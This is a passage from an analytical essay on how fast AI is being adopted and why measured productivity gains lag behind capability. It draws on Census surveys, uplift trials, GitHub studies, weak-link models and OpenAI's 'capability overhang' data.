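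METR didn't trust these results as a guide to the current effect of AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do unaided. Those are probably the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the trial is likely to understate the gain. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions work on other ways to study how benchmark success translates into real effects.

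Uplift studies may become harder to run as adoption rises, since they need people who are willing to work without the product. Asking users how much faster they have become is easier, but the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the company's latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

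The trials also provide little evidence about products outside software. Programming is unusually easy to time because a developer can finish a coding task in an afternoon and know that it is finished. For a lawyer's research tool or a doctor's chatbot, researchers would have to judge the quality of the result as well as measure the hours.

### Adoption: surveys

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the Bureau sends the survey every two weeks to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. The panel covers American employers of every size outside farming. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, puts the average response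 rate for the AI questions at 16%. The Bureau weights the answers to correct for firms that don't reply, but it can't know whether those firms are also less likely to use AI.

At first the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Malik found that the share answering yes rose from about 4% to just over 7% between September 2023 and the spring of 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. If the two series are joined, most of the apparent boom is probably due to the change in wording.

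The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, in response to an executive order. Firms now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison hopes the explanation in brackets will prevent confusion, but notes that nobody yet knows whether the new term will affect the answers.

In the last readings under the old term, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, as did 33.5% of those with 100–249 and between 21% and 28% in each smaller size class. Most American employers have fewer than 20 staff, so the average for all firms must be about 23%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the all-firm share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question.

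These figures are percentages of firms, so a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news report on a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 32% is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, not the share who use it themselves, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI. A firm can also count as a non-user while half its staff use chatbots without telling anyone, and Malik suggests that such informal use may be why around 7% of firms answered that they didn't know.

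Other surveys of firms give far higher figures.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | American employers outside farming | 21% to 41%, depending on firm size |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| McKinsey, 2024, as cited by Malik | Firms around the world, with many large ones | 78% |
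| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of its training programme for American small businesses | 86% |

About a fifth to a quarter of small businesses in the Census survey use AI, compared with 86% in the Goldman Sachs survey, although both surveys covered US businesses and took place within weeks of each other. The Goldman Sachs respondents had enrolled in its business programme and are probably more ambitious than most owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that the findings describe only the businesses surveyed. The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy because the Bureau draws its sample from all employers. It is also stricter, since it excludes firms that last used AI a month ago.

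The figures are lower for questions about how intensively firms use AI. Only 15% of businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than two thirds of executives said they use AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week.

Surveys of individuals show a similar pattern. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults since 2024 about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Narayanan quotes their early finding that about 40% of adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which shows the gap between adopting a technology and relying on it. By August 2025, their estimates had risen to about 55% of adults and nearly 6% of work hours. Those figures are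 now more than a year old, and they depend on people's memory of how long they spent with a chatbot, which few people track.

### How long until most firms use AI?

The simplest S-shaped adoption curve is the logistic curve. Let *s* be the share of firms that use AI and *K* the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. On this curve, the ratio of current users to eventual users who haven't started yet, *s* / (*K* − *s*), grows by the same factor in every period of equal length.

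If every firm eventually uses AI, *K* is 100%. The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it grew by a factor of 1.285 over the eight months, from 18/82, or 0.220, to 22/78, or 0.282. At that rate, going from 22% to 50% adoption, where the ratio is 1, would take about five such periods, or 40 months. Going from 22% to 80%, where the ratio is 4, would take about ten and a half periods, or seven years.

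A ceiling of 100% is a high estimate, because some very small firms may never have a use for AI. The next table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings and the same two Census readings.

| Ceiling | Years to 40% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 3.7 | Never |
| 60% | 2.7 | 4.8 | Never |
| 50% | 3.2 | Never | Never |

The ceiling has little effect on the curve over the next two years but largely determines it after that. Two readings from the low part of the curve aren't enough to estimate the ceiling, because all four curves pass exactly through both.

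The forecast is also very sensitive to small errors in the data, including the rounding of the Census figures to whole percentages. If the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, half of all firms would use AI in 2.6 years, but if they were 18.5% and 21.5%, it would take 4.6 years. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

The all-firm share of around 23% in October is close to the curve with a 100% ceiling. Use is growing faster among firms with 250 or more employees, where it rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. By the same formula, if the ceiling is 100%, the share of these large firms using AI would pass 50% in about half a year and 80% in about two and a half years. Since large firms employ a disproportionate share of workers, the typical employee may work for a firm that uses AI well before the typical firm uses it.

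A firm counts as an AI user if somebody in it uses AI once in two weeks, so the adoption curve could reach 80% while AI still assisted with a small share of working hours. These figures are therefore not a forecast of economic effects.

### Does AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) starts from a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of American households that owned or used various technologies over the twentieth century. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies tended to spread faster, with the fitted time to reach 70% falling from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000.

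Epoch AI then extended these trends to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. On those trends, a technology introduced that year would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% were about six months later.

The comparison has some weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It compares individuals with households. Epoch AI fitted the trends only to technologies that eventually reached 70%, which excludes those that never spread that far, and most of its examples are consumer electronics. The starting date is also debatable, since language models existed long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI replies that moving the start back to GPT-3, in 2020, adds only two years and still leaves AI ahead of the trend.

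For firms, Epoch AI used data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards. It estimated that close to 40% of American businesses were paying for AI, and an S-curve fitted to the data reached about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI weighted the figures by sector because Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance, but warned that those customers may still be early adopters. The warning seems right, because more firms should use AI than pay for it, yet over a year later the Census Bureau found only 22% using it. An S-curve fitted to the Census data reaches 80% around 2033.

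Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. This is a fairer comparison than Epoch AI's, because all three figures count people.

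The best-known evidence is a different chart, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide in AI as Normal Technology that the chart compares unlike things. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter started slowly because they depend on network effects, meaning they are of little use until your friends join, whereas ChatGPT is useful to its first user. ChatGPT was also free and, unlike Spotify, did not initially require an invitation, while Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network built on top of Instagram, grew about as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads turned out to be something of a disappointment.

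Narayanan and Kapoor also think the chart stops too early. They attribute the growth in the first two months to curious people who will try any app with enough buzz. A year later, they write, ChatGPT had apparently gone only from 100 million to 200 million users, so growth had slowed sharply. Two months is also too short for people to work out how to fit AI into their jobs, which is the difficult part of diffusion.

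The slowdown didn't last. Epoch AI cites reports in The Information, a technology news site, that ChatGPT had 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December and 500 million in April 2025. These figures don't match Narayanan and Kapoor's, perhaps because one set counts weekly users and the other monthly users. Curious early adopters may explain the first surge, but they can't explain a more than fourfold rise that began over a year later. The objections to the two-month chart are sound, but they don't apply to the comparison with computers and the internet, where growth lasted for years and no network effect held back the PC.

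Price does affect the comparison between AI and the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people first put off going online because a PC was expensive, then paid for a slow connection to a web with few sites. Someone who wants to try a chatbot already has a phone and a connection, because the infrastructure was built for earlier technologies. AI's lead over the PC is real, but much of it comes from removing the cost of access. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this probably made diffusion slightly faster, and made it feel dramatically faster because everyone now has to decide whether to adopt each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

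"Slightly" seems too weak for the number of users, given the gap of 25 to 35 percentage points that Bick and colleagues found. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is stronger on intensity of use, though the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI calculates that the volume of text passing through OpenAI's systems per user may have risen as much as twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024, though longer answers from the models may explain part of the rise. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in April 2025, and that share had probably been falling. The Pew Research Center found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they interacted with chatbots, but a Gallup poll found that frequent use rose from 11% to 19% between 2023 and June 2025. Nobody has comparable data on how many hours a week people spent with a PC in 1984, so we don't know whether AI is ahead of the older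 technologies in intensity of use.

### What the laboratories' revenue measures

Revenue measures adoption by adding up what users and firms pay for access, so it gives more weight to those who use more or pay higher prices. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was about $70 billion. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue earned over the past year.

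Revenue can grow this fast without AI spreading widely, because a small number of people can spend a lot. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges outside customers, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If 100,000 people elsewhere worked like the median researcher for 250 days a year, they would spend $60 billion, about as much as either company's reported revenue. Revenue can also understate how widely AI has spread, because most people who use chatbots pay nothing.

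A sale also doesn't show that the product worked. A firm may buy subscriptions for all its employees and find that few use them, but its payments will still count until it cancels. Renewals would be better evidence that buyers find AI worth the money.

### Adaptation: economic statistics

If organisations are changing to suit AI, the change should eventually appear in productivity, employment and output. In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who writes that US GDP growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson concludes that this is what one would expect of a normal general-purpose technology.

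National productivity growth is a weak test of AI's economic effect. Narayanan puts the likely gain in labour productivity from early adoption at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which is the share of work hours assisted by AI (0.5–3.5%) multiplied by an assumed gain of 25% in those hours. National productivity growth can easily vary by more than that from one year to the next, so economists would have trouble detecting the gain even if AI were producing all of it. Average growth is enough to rule out a very large effect so far, but not to distinguish a small effect from none. For the same reason, one good year for productivity wouldn't prove that AI had caused it.

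Asking firms directly avoids some of this noise. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The productivity gain executives expect is a little under half a percentage point a year, which would be welcome but would not transform an economy. Their forecast may also be wrong, since the METR developers badly misjudged AI's effect even on work they had just finished.

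GDP and unemployment measure only some of the possible results of adaptation, not adaptation itself. A profession could spend years rewriting its rules and pricing before any national statistic changed. Narrower counts measure adaptation more directly. In the Goldman Sachs survey, as The Tribune reports it, 84% of business owners who use AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some, while about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The numbers of businesses authorised under Arizona's and Utah's legal experiments are a similar measure. These numbers are local, but they record an institution changing its rules, and someone could collect the equivalent for hospitals, courts and schools.

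## How can capability grow fast while output barely moves?

On METR's earlier plot, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than twentyfold in a year and a half. But the share of working hours that generative AI saved in the United States rose only from 1.4% to 2.2% over the year and a half to spring 2026. Both trends can hold because a better model speeds up only the work that people use it for.

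### Hours and savings

Narayanan used survey figures from 2024 to estimate that AI raises productivity by at most 0.875 percentage points, but people now use AI in a larger share of their work hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted with 6.3% of all work hours, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. If the gain in those hours is 25%, as Narayanan assumed, the effect would now be about 1.6%, nearly twice his highest figure.

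The 25% no longer has to be assumed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people who used AI for work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, and count everybody else's saving as zero. In the second quarter of 2026, the time saved came to 2.17% of all hours worked. In every 100 hours worked, people spent 6.3 on AI-assisted work that would otherwise have taken about 8.5, a saving of 26%, which is almost exactly Narayanan's figure. Someone who needs 26% less time works 34% faster, so the gain in output per hour across the whole workforce is about 2.2%, not 1.6%.

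That is the total gain since before anyone used these tools. The saving was 1.41% at the end of 2024, so it has grown by about half a percentage point a year. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect roughly the same yearly gain over the next three years.

The 2.2% figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of the time AI saves them, as METR's first trial showed, and they answer this survey in brackets that run from less than one extra hour to more than four. Workers may also spend the saved time on breaks instead of producing more, and the survey doesn't subtract the time colleagues lose checking the results. In early 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, estimated that savings of 5.4% among users would raise the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%, less than the 1.4% of hours they had recorded as saved.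 The same proportional reduction would lower 2.2% to about 1.7%.

The official figures also show some sign of a gain. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar margin in Europe and the United States. The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that were already improving may have been quicker to try AI.

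### What bottlenecks do to a speed-up

Suppose AI handles a share *s* of some piece of work and does that share *k* times as fast as people did. The rest takes as long as it always has. The whole job then takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its old time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Speeding up part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. Suppose AI can do three hours of a ten-hour job. If it does them ten times as fast, they shrink to 18 minutes and the job takes 7.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.37. If it does them instantly, the job still takes seven hours, a speed-up of 1.43, so making AI more than ten times as fast saves at most another 18 minutes.

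| Share of the work AI handles | AI twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same reasoning applies to the survey. If AI had instantly done all the work it assisted with, Americans would have needed 93.7 hours for what would take about 102 without it, a gain of 9%. Their actual gain is about 2%. So a perfect model would add at most about seven percentage points if the same people used it for the same tasks. Larger gains would require people to use AI for more of their work.

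Workers now use AI widely, but not for much of their work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. It also reports that for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it. With a threshold of half instead of a fifth, the figures fall to 40% of occupations and less than 3% of tasks.

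Economists call a more general version of the bottleneck argument "weak links". It goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs every step to go well, one bad step wastes the work done well in the others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used the idea in 2011 to help explain why some countries stay poor, and he and several co-authors have since applied it to AI.

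Their models depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is high for buses and trams, and zero for left and right shoes. If the elasticity between tasks is above 1, an economy can do more of the tasks AI does well and less of the others. If it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and total output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of some of them. In Jones's 2026 version, fully automating tasks that account for a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*) (the last column of the table). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that this limit corresponds to an elasticity of one half.

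The limit also tightens as technology improves. When a task gets cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so the next improvement adds less to total output. Farming, for example, became so much more productive that rich countries now spend little of their income on crops, and doubling harvests again would barely raise their national income.

### Software, from code to customer

Software is the best place to check this, because programmers leave a record at each stage of production. A programmer saves changes as a "commit", then opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review and accept them. Eventually somebody packages the project as a release that users can install. If weak links matter, AI should raise the number of commits much more than the number of releases.

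Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data to find out when each first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it undetected. The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types, "sync" agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and "async" agents work through a whole task on their own and submit a pull request.

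| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

To check whether people try new tools when they are busy anyway, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed a burst of activity that soon vanished, and those who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on any machine, settled at 23% more commits. The 109% increase for sync agents is well above both.

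The last column needs more care than the others because Demirer and colleagues added up effects measured on different groups of developers, the autocomplete group as far back as 2022. The column also includes no release effect for async agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Without async agents, the gain in commits would be about 145% instead of 180%, still far above the 30% gain in releases.

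The percentages also average each person's gain, so they can differ from growth in the total. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. AI tools helped less active developers most in this study, so averaging explains part of the gap between a 180% gain and the national statistics, even without any bottleneck.

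Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Who is using AI to code?* and reached a much smaller number. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of the functions in the United States and that this raised the quarterly number of code contributions by 3.6%.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete figures. Each stage combines the output of the stage below it with human effort, and they hold the human effort fixed. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, output at the next grows by

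(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight on the stage below, and the power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means strong complements. An infinite *G* gives 1.59, so unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. After all five steps from lines of code to releases, the gain falls to 9%, less than the 10% that autocomplete already achieved.

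Sync agents, however, raised releases by 20%, above that ceiling, because they also help with commits and pull requests. That leaves fewer purely human stages to limit the gain. On this evidence, an AI tool's effect on output depends more on which stages it reaches than on how much code it writes. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and in reality a programmer who saves time on writing code can spend some of it on reviewing.

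Releasing more software doesn't necessarily lead to more use. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months didn't rise on either store or on Google Play. For iPhone apps, Demirer and colleagues had to use the number of ratings as a stand-in for downloads. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

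Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps haven't benefited consumers, even those with niche tastes. I think that's too strong. If the monthly number of new apps doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number that finds one still rises from 10,500 to 14,000. They are more cautious about the cause, and say they can't tell whether the new apps are worse or users just haven't discovered them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the gain.

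In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their accepted pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

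AI doesn't account for all of that. The firm didn't choose at random who used AI, so the study compares each developer's count before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. By this comparison, AI raised output by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute to the passage of time some gains that grew as people used AI more. They call their results an upper bound for the industry, because the firm was keen on AI and didn't limit spending.

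The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But reviewers had more to check. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring about sudden breakages but not about slower damage, such as code that nobody at the firm understands. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The study did not measure what the added code did for the firm's customers or revenue.

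The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found among experienced developers on mature open-source projects, and with the idea that AI brings benefits sooner where there is less existing work to fit it into.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. In the company's records, they grew with each developer's accumulated use, from about 12% at the start to a doubling after nine months, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects rose around major model launches, and they attribute most of the gains to the models. If they are right, better methods improve coding within months, and most of the delay comes in the later stages.

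### Gains that arrive late

Low productivity today could also come before a larger gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in 2021. A new general-purpose technology requires spending on retraining, better data and redesigned processes, and national accounts mostly don't count this spending as investment.

Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual jobs for two years to rebuild its processes around AI. Sales fall by about 5% while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls, even though the five are producing something valuable. If the new processes later let the 100 people sell 20% more, measured productivity jumps, and statisticians attribute the whole jump to that year's work. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards, and follows a J-shaped curve.

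Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*. They are researchers at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they argue from examples rather than data. They think most organisations still use AI to speed up tasks inside workflows designed for people, where "faster drafting still waits on approvals", like the factory owners who switched to electricity but kept their old drive shafts. Rebuilding the workflow requires clear rules on who answers for an agent's mistakes, data that machines can read, and a reason to take the risk. Established firms have the money to rebuild but little wish to disrupt a business that works, while new firms are more motivated but have less money. Rothschild and colleagues aren't sure that productivity will dip, and think it may instead grow slowly before it speeds up.

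The J-curve is a plausible explanation, but it can also excuse weak results, because the bottom of a J looks the same as a technology that doesn't do much. The J-curve attributes the early dip to investment, so a fall in productivity at firms that are retraining staff and redesigning processes would support it. Most of the AI-using firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal AI policy. A firm without one is probably not in the middle of a costly reorganisation, so its flat results are weak evidence of later gains.

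### When the gap would close

Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but they don't by themselves make the rise slow. If AI fully took over 30% of all work within five years, the resulting 1.43-fold gain would add about 7% a year to growth in output per hour, an extraordinary rate. Spread over twenty years, the same gain would add about 1.8% a year. The forecast of slow impact therefore depends on how quickly *s*, the share of work AI takes over, rises.

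AI-assisted work hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of the total in about a year and a half. They would reach 30% in about sixteen years if they kept adding the same number of percentage points each year, or in about five and a half if they kept growing by the same proportion. Even then, AI would only be assisting with those hours, not doing the work alone.

Growth would look very different as *s* approached one, because most of the gain comes at the end. In the table above, moving from 50% to 90% of the work raises the ceiling from 2 to 10, and moving from 90% to 99% raises it to 100. A long period of slow growth is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the last human steps are automated. AI researchers have tended to expect those steps to last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which the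 median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69-year gap between those dates.

The gap between capability and output could also close before AI does nearly everything, if AI took over the work of reorganising firms. The weak-link model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but the software company has already loosened that constraint by handing reviews to machines. An AI that could redesign a firm's processes as well as work within them would shorten the delay that the J-curve describes.

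New goods can also get around a bottleneck, because they change the list of tasks, which the formula treats as fixed. A lawyer who drafts faster still has to wait for the judge, but two companies that let an automated service settle their disputes no longer need the draft or the judge. Rothschild and colleagues describe a similar change in shopping, in which a buyer's agent would negotiate with sellers' agents and nobody would browse a website. This kind of growth would come from making some work unnecessary, so a measure of time saved on existing tasks would miss much of it.

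Slow firms also don't have to change for output to grow if, as Newman suggested, nimbler rivals push them out. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on an economics blog, makes the same point in reply to the trading firm Citadel Securities, which had argued that slow adoption would prevent an AI-driven growth explosion. The post adds that a small share of firms could then account for a large share of output. The blogger concedes that very productive and very unproductive firms often survive in the same industry, which suggests that competition removes the laggards slowly. It might remove them faster if the productivity gap were much larger than usual.

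Today an economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the last. The strongest argument for fast growth is that a system that did a worker's whole job would remove that limit. Suppose such a system cost $100,000 and produced $100,000 worth of output a year after running costs. An economy that reinvested a quarter of that output would expand its artificial workforce by 25% a year, or more if AI research made each new system cheaper than the one before.

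Economists who take this view can also cite recent evidence. Each generation of coding tools has reached a later stage of production than the one before. According to TechInformed, an Atlanta Fed working paper found productivity gains and forecasts that they will strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

According to the weak-link argument, something essential always stays scarce. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they allow for fixed factors that can hold growth back even as AI approaches human ability in all areas. Possible examples are energy, land and judges' time. But the limit on output can be very high. If only 5% of work still required people, the formula would allow output per hour to rise twentyfold, so the weak-link argument rules out unlimited growth but not a transformed economy.

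## How much can existing models do that no one yet uses?

Methods are improving fast while output moves slowly, partly because some existing capability goes unused. A product overhang is capability that existing models have but no usable product yet delivers. A usage overhang is capability that a product offers but few of its users use.

Suppose a model could compare a new contract with every contract a law firm has signed. If no software connects the model to the firm's files, that is a product overhang, and the lawyers can do little about it until a developer builds the connection. If the software has a button for the comparison and the lawyers never press it, that is a usage overhang, which training or a better-placed button might remove.

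### Who talks about an overhang

Boris Cherny, creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses "product overhang" in the first sense. In a 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls that when he joined Anthropic in September 2024, coding tools mostly finished the line a programmer was typing. He and his colleagues suspected that the model could do more. To learn Anthropic's programming interface, he spent a couple of days writing a small program that ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model wrote a script, in a language he didn't know, to open his music player and find out. A fifth of Anthropic's engineers began using the first internal version on the day he released it.

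Cherny says he has the same feeling about today's models. But his account of 2024 isn't entirely consistent, because he also says that Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model of the time, could do little more than fancy autocomplete. Perhaps the overhang was small at first and grew as Anthropic put better models into a program that was ready for them. It's hard to know, because the only sure way to prove a product overhang exists is to build the product.

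OpenAI prefers the term "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), its report for governments, defines this as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, used the term more broadly the same month to mean the gap between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it (Fortune, 2026). By her definition, a firm that uses AI heavily but hasn't reorganised its work would still have an overhang. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company would address the overhang through better products. Depending on how the term is used, closing the overhang could therefore mean training users, reorganising firms or improving products.

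To measure how much of its models' capability goes unused, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates to work through a question before answering. The heaviest ChatGPT Plus subscribers (the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool and 14% had never tried reasoning.

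These figures show that people use ChatGPT very unevenly, but that is weak evidence of waste, because the median user may already use it as much as they want to. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits these features would both use them more and save more time. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates reasoning tokens with productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use.

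The analyst Benedict Evans is more sceptical. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argues that ChatGPT can't have transformed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He suspects that people talk of a gap between what models can do and how they are used to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a strong enough need. If he is right, these users are behaving sensibly, and the unused capability is worth less to them than one would expect from benchmark scores.

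### Reasoning models in ChatGPT

The clearest case of a usage overhang is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, initially to paying customers. To use one in ChatGPT, people had to pick it from a confusing menu of models, and few did. On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive Sam Altman posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

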